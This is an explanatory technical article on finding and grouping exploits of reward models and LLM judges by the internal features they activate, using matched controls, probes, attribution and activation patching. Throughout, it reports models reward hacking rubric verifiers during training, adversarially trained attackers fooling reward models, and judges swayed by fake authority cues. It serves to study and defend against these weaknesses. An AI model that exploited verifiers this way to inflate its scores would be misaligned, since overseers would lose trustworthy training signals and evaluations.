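# Grouping verifier exploits by the internal features they activate

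## What it means to group exploits by what they activate

A learned verifier is a trained model that scores or accepts the output of another model. The two common kinds are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is a language model with an extra layer, called the head, that turns its last internal state into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade an answer with a score or a yes/no verdict. Developers use both kinds to compare systems, filter data and supply the training signal for new language models.

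An exploit is an output that the verifier scores higher than its quality warrants. Training against a verifier tends to turn up exploits even when nobody looks for them, because each round makes the model more likely to produce answers that the verifier scored highly. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an error that varies from answer to answer. Selecting for high scores then selects for both quality and error, and once quality becomes hard to improve, error becomes the easier way to raise the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives two reasons why the error can grow large. Strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the verifier's training data barely covered, where its scores extrapolate badly. A verifier also compresses many criteria into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the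 same score.

The number of exploits found against a verifier is a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses it has. Grouping exploits by internal features is an attempt to estimate that second number by recording what each exploit changes in the verifier's computation and putting together the exploits that change the same things. There is some evidence that a verifier's internals contain information missing from its score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), genuine and exploitative answers with rewards above 0.85 overlapped heavily in score but separated along a direction inside the reward model. The evidence is weak for answers that gamed coding tasks, because the sample had 303 exploits and only 2 genuine answers. The sample for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was more balanced, with 74 exploits and 32 genuine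 answers.

### The score as a linear readout

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, and the last layer's vector at the final token is the last hidden state, h. In most reward models the head does nothing more than take a weighted sum of the entries of h:

r = w·h + b

Here r is the reward, w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, bases every measurement on this equation. The reward rises as h moves along w, the readout direction, and does not change when h moves at right angles to it. Some reward models have no single w. ArmoRM, one of the two models that Nadaf tested, combines nineteen objectives with weights that depend on the prompt.

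An LLM judge has no reward head, but a yes/no verdict works the same way. The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying h with a vector that belongs to that token. Write u_yes and u_no for the vectors of the two verdict tokens. Leaving aside constants, the difference of the two logits is

z_yes − z_no = (u_yes − u_no)·h

which is the log of the odds of "yes" against "no". So a judge has a readout direction too, namely u_yes − u_no. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the equation still holds at the token where the verdict appears, but the exploit may have done its work earlier, by changing the reasoning.

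Linearity makes it easy to compare an exploit with a matched control, a version of the same output without the feature suspected of fooling the verifier. Subtract one from the other and the constant drops out:

Δr = w·Δh

Every exploit that raises the score above its control's must therefore move h at least partly along w. Because this follows from arithmetic, it isn't evidence that the exploits share a weakness. In a toy verifier with two internal dimensions and w = (1, 1), one exploit might shift h by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2). Both gain two points, but the shifts are at right angles. Whatever distinguishes or unites exploits must come from the rest of Δh or from the earlier layers that produced it. Those layers are not linear, which causes most of the difficulty.

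### The tools in brief

An activation is the vector that any layer computes for a token. A direction is a line through the space of these vectors, and a model often represents a property, such as whether a text hedges, by how far the activation extends along a direction. A probe is a simple classifier or direction that researchers fit to activations to detect a property. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest kind of probe, which is the average activation of answers with the property minus the average activation of answers without it.

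Attribution estimates how much each internal part, such as a single layer, contributed to a score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active, is a feature. Ideally a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "this text contains a reference", but it may not.

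These tools describe a computation, and researchers test the description by intervening. In steering, they add a direction to the activations to see how the score changes, and in nulling, they remove a direction to see whether an effect disappears.

### Why surface types miscount weaknesses

Most catalogues of exploits sort them by how they look or what they target. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts 12 judge biases into four categories. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels, from surface traits such as wordiness up to tampering with the tools and tests around the model. These lists help people check their coverage, but 12 types of bias could come from more or fewer than 12 weaknesses.

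An answer with a fake citation and an answer that claims expert consensus look different, but both might work because the verifier gives credit whenever somebody credible appears to have vouched for the content. Such cues do influence judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over answers labelled as coming from an ordinary human, a language model or an unknown source. Such cues can sway even a judge that can check the facts itself. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows but still failed the run because of a false note from an "expert" that the migration was faulty.

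It is harder to establish whether the citation and the consensus claim exploit the same weakness. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It estimated a direction for each of several types of cue inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model acting as judge, then steered with one type's direction on answers chosen for another. For unfavourable citation cues (marks that cast doubt on a source), the type's own direction shifted scores by 1.62 points on a ten-point scale, compared with an average of 0.71 for the directions of three other types and 0.21 for random directions. For notes that most reviewers disliked the answer, the figures were 3.43, 1.38 and 0.31. So the types partly overlap. But the averages don't show how well the citation and consensus directions substitute for each other, and these cues lowered scores. The favourable versions were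 hardly exploits on this judge by the definition above, since inserted citations left the average score almost unchanged and claims of approval by reviewers reduced it by 0.46 points.

Whether two exploits share a weakness may also depend on the verifier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), authority cues still biased current LLM judges, while appeals to majority opinion biased none of those tested. Even if the two cues exploit a common weakness in some older judge, they evidently need not do so in a newer one. Exploits therefore have to be regrouped when the verifier changes.

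Counting surface types can also treat two different exploits as one. Two long answers may both beat better, shorter ones, one because the verifier rewards length itself and the other because its additional sentences sound polished and confident. Fein and colleagues tested length on its own by having a model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded solutions, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias. If a long answer wins under one of those newer models, length is probably not the reason, so "length exploit" would probably be the wrong label.

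Attacks that fit the same narrow label can differ widely in how often they succeed. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave eight reward models pairs of a sound answer and a doctored one of similar length and structure. Three of their subcategories involve fake or unsupported authority. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, ranked the sound answer higher in 34%, 87% and 46% of the pairs in these subcategories. Another small model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did so in 94%, 81% and 96%. Treating all three subcategories as a single "fake authority" weakness would hide these differences.

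### Three meanings of "same mechanism"

If two exploits turn out to be related inside a verifier, "the same mechanism" could mean at least three things.

The exploits may share a representation, meaning that, compared with their controls, they move the activations in nearly the same direction or switch on the same SAE features. They may share a causal path, in which the same internal parts carry the effect from the words of the answer to the score, and undoing the change in those parts cancels each exploit's gain in score. Or they may share a repair, so that one change to the verifier stops them all. Authors do not always say which they mean. Fein and colleagues are unusually explicit. They call an intervention "mechanistic" if removing a direction measurably changes the reward, and they make no claim about the circuit behind it.

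Two exploits can activate the same representation through different paths. A reward model could recognise citations with one set of attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and consensus claims with another, and both sets could write to a single direction that stands for "somebody credible approves". Disabling the heads behind the citation effect would then leave the consensus exploit working. A representation may also play no part in the score. In the judge that Xu and colleagues studied, the activations register many cues that do not change the grade. The researchers could use these activations to tell manipulated inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.97 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), but predicting whether the score would drop was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

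Work on models that generate text shows the opposite case, in which distinct representations share a path. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery, and could steer each without disturbing the others. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three styles of sycophancy (warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoiding) across 948 situations. A classifier identified the style from the text alone with 57.8% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onward. Yet the styles used largely the same attention heads. The abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry", but the detailed findings report specialised heads for only one of the three styles. The styles also share one dominant direction and differ only in smaller components, so the probe's perfect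 accuracy is a weaker result than it sounds. Whether the styles count as "the same representation" depends on whether one measures how well they align or how well a probe can tell them apart.

Reward models offer a cruder example. For each of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, Nadaf listed the ten parts of one reward model that contributed most to the score. The four lists were nearly identical, and most of the parts came from the last few layers. Late layers contribute to nearly every score, so overlap at that level of detail is little evidence that two qualities as different as safety and verbosity are related.

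A shared repair can exist without either of the others. Liu and colleagues estimated a direction for each of three or four kinds of attack and then removed all of them from the readout vector w in one edit. On the targeted attacks, the share of pairs in which the sound answer won rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. The edit worked on several kinds of attack only because it combined a separate fix for each. In the extreme case, setting w to zero would stop every exploit but also disable the verifier. A repair is more informative if it also stops exploits that weren't used to fit it. On the untargeted attacks, the gains were small and uneven. The paper's text reports improvement for all eight reward models, but its results table shows improvement for five and a slight decline for three.

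Exploits can share a representation or a path and still have no simple repair. Jain and colleagues could produce most of the ingratiating style by injecting a few directions into a neutral run, but removing those directions from an ingratiating run changed the output by less than 7%, because the model also carried the information elsewhere. A repair can also damage useful behaviour. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured a user's wrong suggestion in at least 24% of cases, on questions they otherwise got right. Nulling the direction for user agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other damage.

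Which meaning matters depends on the use. A developer deciding how many patches to write cares about shared repair, while someone predicting which new exploits will work cares more about the causal path. Shared representation takes the least compute to measure, since it needs only a forward pass on each exploit and its control, and it is what a clustering algorithm groups by. It is best treated as a source of hypotheses about the other two.

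### The order of work

That suggests four steps. No published study seems to have applied all four steps to attacks from an adversarial prover, a model trained to get wrong answers past a verifier. The evidence for each step therefore comes from separate work, much of it on cues that researchers wrote by hand.

Researchers first collect exploits, each with a matched control, and check that the verifier scores the exploit higher. They then use attribution, probes or SAE features to turn each pair into a signature, a vector that records what the exploit changed inside the verifier. Exploits with similar signatures form candidate groups, which researchers test with interventions that could disprove them. If nulling a direction fitted to half of a group's exploits leaves the other half as effective as before, the group fails the test of shared repair, even if its signatures cluster tightly.

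## Collecting exploits and matched controls

A high score counts as an exploit only if something other than the verifier shows that the answer didn't deserve it. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) set two conditions for a genuine reward-model failure: the answer must clearly belong to the good or the bad class, and the score must contradict that class. One run of the reward model gives the score, but checking the class requires a reference for true quality. The usual references are known correct answers, a panel of stronger graders, and human raters, and each misses different errors.

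### Deciding that a score is wrong

Known answers are easy to check against and hard to dispute. If a mathematics problem has a recorded solution, any wrong solution that the verifier accepts is an exploit. But a script that compares final answers will miss an invented derivation that happens to end in the right number, and most questions people ask language models have no recorded answer. Pathmanathan and Huang worked around this by choosing each answer's class in advance. Their bad answers came from a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write what people would reject. Because it may not always do so, they also had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check that each answer belonged to its intended class.

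Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relied on a panel. They trained language models on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. One LLM judge, the training verifier, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted share of met criteria became the reward. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, without influencing the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and computed

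exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Before any training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that most of the panel rejected in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts. That figure is a share of all verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that exploits are much more common among recent score gains than in a random sample of graded answers.

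The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B also scored about 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a rejection has to be unanimous. This claim is more plausible for GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 76.3 and 74.5, than for GPT-OSS-120B. The answers the experts labelled came from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against these verifiers.

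A panel's verdict also depends on whether it has the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and far less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded including content. A verifier that credits such an answer may be applying its rubric correctly, in which case its activations contain no error. Researchers should keep these exploits of the rubric separate from exploits of the verifier.

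Human raters come closest to providing the judgment a reward model is supposed to imitate, but they are expensive. A persuasive answer can also mislead them, so a high rating doesn't rule out misleading content. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. It also increased weasel words by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1% on a political neutrality benchmark.

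Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used human and model graders on the same kind of attack, which makes it possible to see how far the two diverge. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. While the target's score R₁ stays above its average for an ordinary model's answers to the prompt, the attacker receives

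R₁ − λR₂

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is a weight, typically above 1. The researchers then keep only answers for which this difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Such a gap is grounds for suspicion and no more. In a synthetic test, it had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the attacks (−0.70).

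To confirm an attack, Bukharin and colleagues paired the adversarial answer with another one. The attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial answer and the reference preferred the other. Four human annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The LLM judges compared each pair in both orders and had to choose the same answer both times.

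| Target reward model | Success according to humans | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For the 70B model, the choice of reference changes the success rate from 83% to 24%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the same answers may fool LLM judges, which would make the attacks look less successful than they are. LLM judges can also overcount successes. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded against the Skywork model 56% of the time according to DeepSeek-R1, but 20% according to humans. It therefore makes sense for people to check a sample from every source of exploits before trusting a panel with the rest.

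### Why a grouping belongs to one verifier

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each target. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly between the Skywork model and the Nemotron models, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

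This is weaker evidence for verifier-specific exploits than it looks. The 70B model served as the second reward model in the attacks on the other two, so the attacker learned to write answers that the 70B model scored low. That training partly explains why the attacks failed to transfer to it. Adv-RM also misses exploits that fool both reward models, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues are evidence against verifier-specific exploits. They had GPT-5.4 describe the structure of each verifier error in a sentence, then sorted 53,447 cases into three types: crediting a criterion when only part of it was met, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a loosely related point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. However, these types describe behaviour, and two verifiers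 could both overlook half of a criterion for different internal reasons.

A coordinate of one verifier's signatures has no corresponding meaning in another model, so researchers can't pool signatures from two verifiers and cluster them. They can still ask whether the two verifiers group the same exploits together. They also have to confirm that each exploit works on the verifier under study, and check again after retraining. Bukharin and colleagues' attack no longer succeeded after they had retrained a reward model on its own adversarial examples for two rounds.

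### Changing one thing

A confirmed exploit shows that the score is too high, but not which property of the answer raised it. To find out, researchers build a matched control by changing only the suspected property, keeping the question and content fixed, and checking that quality is the same. An unbiased verifier would give both versions the same score on average, so a consistent gap is an error that the property causes. The versions can differ in quality if the control is the better one. For example, removing gibberish improves an answer, so if it then scores lower, the error is even clearer.

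Sometimes the property is in a separate piece of text, and deleting that piece is enough to make the control. Four of the seven cue types that Xu and colleagues used leave the answer itself identical. But a confident tone runs through the whole text, so removing it requires a rewrite. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how misleading these side effects can be and proposed a correction, which is to rewrite twice. Let y be an answer with the property, y₀ a rewrite without it, and y₀₁ a rewrite of y₀ that restores it. The obvious estimate of the property's effect compares y with y₀. Theirs compares the two rewrites:

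single rewrite: R(y) − R(y₀)

double rewrite: R(y₀₁) − R(y₀)

They tested this on a property that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 at first, −5.6 after the rewrite, and −5.6 after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −2.0, which wrongly suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite error grew with the number of typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

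The correction is exact on average if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the property's effect without interacting with it. Obtaining a signature would mean subtracting activations instead of scores. This requires a stronger assumption, because two changes can interact inside the verifier without the interaction affecting the score. Reber and colleagues tested the correction only on scores. Clustering also needs a usable signature for each exploit, but random rewriting errors cancel only over many answers, so it helps to average several rewrites per exploit. Finally, y₀₁ has to be scored again, because the rewriter may remove the detail that fooled the verifier, and then the pair no longer contains the exploit.

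### Confounds that produce false groups

If exploits are consistently longer than their controls, every signature will include the verifier's response to extra text, and unrelated exploits will look alike. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the average answer grew to 4.1 times its original length during training, so exploits from late in training could form their own group just because they are long. A second control, padded with neutral text to the exploit's length, helps separate the effect of length from that of the exploit. However, across several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length with double rewriting than by comparing average scores, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison.

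Pairing each exploit with a control on the same question removes much of the influence of topic, but not all of it, because the verifier isn't linear. The same false citation may change the activations differently in a medical answer than in a legal one, so the exploits may still group by subject. Differences between questions can even reverse a trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts, answers that met more of the rubric appeared to contain no more incorrect claims than other answers, or even fewer, because hard prompts had both low rubric scores and many errors. After they subtracted each prompt's average, higher rubric scores went with more incorrect claims.

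Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour the style of particular language models, so it matters which model writes the text. If one model writes the exploits and another writes the controls, every signature will include the difference between their styles, which could put all the exploits in a single group. Double rewriting also helps with this problem, because the same model writes both members of each pair.

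Score level is harder to remove. Exploits with larger gains necessarily move further along the readout direction, so a clustering algorithm may only separate large gains from small ones. Xu and colleagues checked for this by recolouring a map of their activations by score and by dataset, and neither matched the clusters. A broader check is to predict each exploit's group from its length, topic, source and score gain alone. If the predictions are accurate, the groups may reflect little else.

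### Keeping only the exploits that worked

Many attempted exploits don't change the score. Xu and colleagues discarded these exploits and their matched controls when estimating the directions, because a pair without a score change contains no failure to explain. Averaging in hundreds of such pairs would also dilute whatever the successful ones share. If an LLM judge's scores vary between runs, researchers should score the selected pairs again, because some will have passed the threshold by chance.

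If the failed attempts are discarded, a pattern found in the successful ones may not be why they worked, and we can't check whether the failures shared it. Suppose 60 of 200 answers with a false citation fool a verifier, and all 60 activate a feature for academic writing. If the 140 failures activate it just as strongly, the feature reflects the citation and cannot explain why some attempts worked.

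Selecting only successful attempts can also make exploits appear to form groups that don't exist. Suppose two unrelated properties, A and B, are each present in half of all attempts, and an attempt succeeds if it has at least one of them. Over all attempts, their correlation is zero. Among the successes, a third have only A, a third have only B and a third have both, so the correlation is −0.5. This makes A and B look like signs of two separate families of exploit, although the negative correlation comes only from excluding the failed attempts.

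Researchers should keep failed exploit attempts as a comparison set, each with its control and both scores. They can propose groups using only the successful exploits, then check whether the feature proposed for each group is weaker or absent in failures of the same surface type. For rubric-based verifiers, they can also compare exploits with cases where the panel accepts the new credit, because the score increase in those cases was justified.

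Researchers should also reserve some exploits for later tests before anyone looks at the signatures. A random split is not enough, because if near-copies of one attack land on both sides, the reserved exploits will seem to confirm almost any group. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that Adv-RM's examples are not very diverse, because adding more than about 1,000 of them to the training data made results worse. It is safer to reserve whole questions and whole attack runs. Near-duplicates should be removed first, since otherwise the largest group may only be the trick that the attacker repeated most often.

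## Tracing the score to the verifier's internal parts

Attribution estimates how much each internal part of the verifier contributes to the exploit's gain over the matched control. Together, these estimates can serve as the exploit's signature. Four methods are in common use. The ones that need less compute are approximations, and making the same error on two exploits can make them look related when they are not.

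The parts are easy to list. Each layer has an attention block, made up of attention heads, and an MLP, a small network that processes one token at a time. Each token has a running vector, and both blocks read this vector and add their output to it. The final vector at the last token is therefore a sum:

h = e + Σ (attnₗ + mlpₗ)

Here e is the token's starting vector, and attnₗ and mlpₗ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these blocks.

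### Projecting outputs on the readout direction

Since the reward is w·h + b, it is also a sum over blocks:

r = w·e + Σ (w·attnₗ + w·mlpₗ) + b

Nadaf's reward-lens library computes each of these terms. Subtracting the control's term from the exploit's gives a block's direct contribution to the gain and needs only one forward pass per text. For a judge's yes/no verdict, u_yes − u_no replaces w. Most models rescale the final vector before passing it to the head. Nadaf treats this rescaling as part of w, which is an approximation because the scale depends on the text.

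The projection measures only the part of a block's output that lies along w. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 detects a citation, and an MLP in layer 28 turns that signal into a higher score. If the layer 5 output is orthogonal to w, the projection attributes the whole gain to layer 28. An exploit that starts in a different block but also raises the score through layer 28 could then have the same signature.

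### Gradient times activation difference

Attribution patching includes indirect effects. Call a part's activation a_E on the exploit and a_C on the control. Write r(a) for the exploit's score as a function of that one activation, with the text and all other inputs to the later layers held fixed. The quantity of interest is how far the score would fall if this part behaved as it does on the control:

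D = r(a_E) − r(a_C)

Attribution patching estimates D with a straight line:

D ≈ ∇r(a_E)·(a_E − a_C)

The gradient ∇r lists how fast the score rises with each entry of the activation, accounting for all the computation in later layers. The method takes little compute because one backward pass replaces many separate interventions, as Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

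At the vector the head reads, the gradient is w for every text. In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the text, and researchers can assign the layer 5 MLP in the example its share of the gain. They can also cluster the gradients themselves, but unlike the product, a gradient describes what the verifier is sensitive to rather than what the exploit changed.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

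A straight line is a poor estimate if the score levels off. Take the function that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

s = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Let x be the strength of some cue, such as how authoritative a source sounds, and s the credit the verifier gives for it. The credit rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the control has x = 0 and the exploit has x = 2, so the cue raises s by 1. The gradient at the exploit is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 × 2 = 0. Using the gradient at the control, which is 1, gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is also off by 1.

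Successful exploits may be especially prone to this error, since an attacker that trains against the verifier has an incentive to push a cue past the point where it stops raising the score. In networks with smoother functions, the gradient shrinks without reaching zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example f = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

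Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, average the gradient over the whole path from a baseline x′ to the input x. For entry i,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂xᵢ at [x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

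Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network's inputs and recommended a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image. For exploits, the matched control is a better baseline, and the same formula works on a layer's activations. The attributions of all the entries in the layer then add up to r(exploit) − r(control), the gain that needs explaining. In practice, a computer approximates the integral in a finite number of steps, and if the attributions don't add up to the gain, the calculation needs more steps.

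Attribution methods can divide the same correct total differently. Suppose the score is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the strength of a citation and x₂ is the strength of a confident tone, so an exploit needs both. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, integrated gradients assign the whole gain to the citation, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path. An older method from the theory of cost sharing assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". The choice could determine whether this exploit is grouped with the other citation exploits or placed somewhere between citation and tone.

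According to the original paper, integration takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, which is manageable for one layer. Integrating separately for each attention head takes far more compute. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters, using ten steps per head. At that level of detail, intervening on each head directly takes less compute.

### Swapping in the control's activation

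Activation patching measures D without a gradient. Researchers run the verifier on the control and store the activation of one part. They then run it on the exploit, overwrite that part's activation with the stored one, let the later layers recompute, and read the new score. It is convenient to express the result as the fraction of the gain that the patch cancels:

fraction = (r_exploit − r_patched) / (r_exploit − r_control)

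A value of 1 means the patch removes the whole gain, and 0 means it has no effect. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) used an equivalent formula to study how two LLM judges react to errors in summaries. For part of the study, the score was the expected rating, Σ k·P(k), where P(k) is the judge's probability of giving rating k. The expected rating shows small effects that leave the most likely rating unchanged.

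Dividing by the gain also removes much of the difference between large and small exploits. But the fraction is unstable when the gain is close to zero, and Vasava and Jiang excluded pairs whose rating barely moved. Failed attempts, which researchers keep for comparison, have almost no gain by definition, so the raw change in score is the better measure for them.

Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting the exploit's activation into the control's run. Insertion tests whether a part is sufficient to raise the score, while removal tests whether it is necessary, so the two can give opposite results. Suppose two parts both detect a false citation, and either one is enough to raise the score by a point. Removing the signal from one part at a time leaves the gain intact, so both look irrelevant, but inserting it into either part of the control's run raises the score by the full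 point. If the gain requires both parts, removing the signal from either one eliminates it, so each looks responsible for the whole point, but inserting the signal into one at a time does nothing.

Patching is slow because every part needs its own run. On one data-centre GPU, Nadaf took about 30 minutes to patch all 64 blocks for a single pair and about 10 seconds to compute the projections. At these speeds, patching 500 exploits would take 250 hours, and projecting them would take less than an hour and a half.

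### Projection and patching on two reward models

Nadaf's library collects these measurements for reward models. Its main tool, the Reward Lens, projects the running vector onto w after every layer to show at what depth the score gap between two answers appears. Other tools compute each block's direct contribution, patch blocks in either direction or zero their outputs, and test for known biases such as length. The library can also score SAE features and other directions by how well they align with w.

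Nadaf tried it on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, using about 695 answer pairs per model from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. In the Skywork model, the gap did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the quality being scored, and varied much more between pairs.

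The direct contributions did not match the patching effects. Nadaf ranked the 64 blocks by each measure and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On a Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last three MLPs made the largest direct contributions, and the final one contributed 5.6 points. The first two layers had the largest patching effects, including 30.3 points for the first MLP, while the late MLPs had almost none.

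Nadaf attributes the result to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for a change in one late block. This can't fully explain the result for the last MLP. No layer follows it, so apart from the rescaling, nothing can compensate for a change in its output at the last token, and patching it should roughly reproduce its direct contribution. More likely, the patch missed the last token. The software copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text, so if the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its original activation.

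The early effects are hard to interpret too. The 30.3-point effect is almost five times the average score gap of 6.4 between the two answers in helpfulness pairs. When two answers are worded differently, swapping their early activations probably scrambles the text and lowers the score for that reason alone. The correlations also come from only three pairs per model. They are a good reason to check attributions against patching, but they are weak evidence of how well the two would agree on matched pairs that share most of their words. They also concern the projection method, so they don't test attribution patching.

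### A shared evaluator in LLM judges

An LLM judge can give conflicting answers when asked for a rating and for a yes/no verdict on the same text. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such conflicts in five open models and five tasks, from grammar to choosing the better of two answers.

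They attributed the rating to connections between parts. For a connection from a sender S to a receiver R, the estimate is

∇R·(S_clean − S_corrupted)

Attribution patching scores each connection by multiplying the gradient at the receiver by the difference in the sender's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt. The two prompts have the same number of tokens but deserve different ratings. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections to their clean values in the corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating.

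The researchers then traced the yes/no version of each task and compared this network with the rating network. They call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the rest the Task Formatters. In Gemma-3-12B, on the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both networks, 9 only to the rating network and 5 only to the yes/no network. To check whether the shared parts were simply ones the model needs for reading any text, the researchers set the outputs of those parts to zero. Judgment collapsed, but in four of the five models, all except Gemma-3-12B, answers to factual questions generally worsened less than when the researchers disabled the same number of random parts.

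The most direct test transferred the shared activations from a run that gave a five-star rating to a yes/no run that would otherwise answer "No". If the shared parts carry the judgment, the answer should become "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it did in at least 99% of pairs on three tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did in 97% of pairs on sentence similarity but in at most about 5% on the other four tasks. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the Task Formatters but acknowledge that the shared activations may also depend on the format. The evidence for a shared evaluator that works across formats is strong for Qwen2.5-7B and mixed for the other models.

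None of these prompts were exploits, but the division matters for grouping because one exploit could distort the shared evaluation, while another could affect only the branch that turns that evaluation into a rating. Researchers could check by presenting each exploit in both formats. If an exploit raises the rating but never changes the yes/no verdict, the format-specific branch is a good place to look first.

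In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found that a single direction in the model's activations, a simpler structure than a network, tracked its decisions. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", recorded the activation at the last token, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

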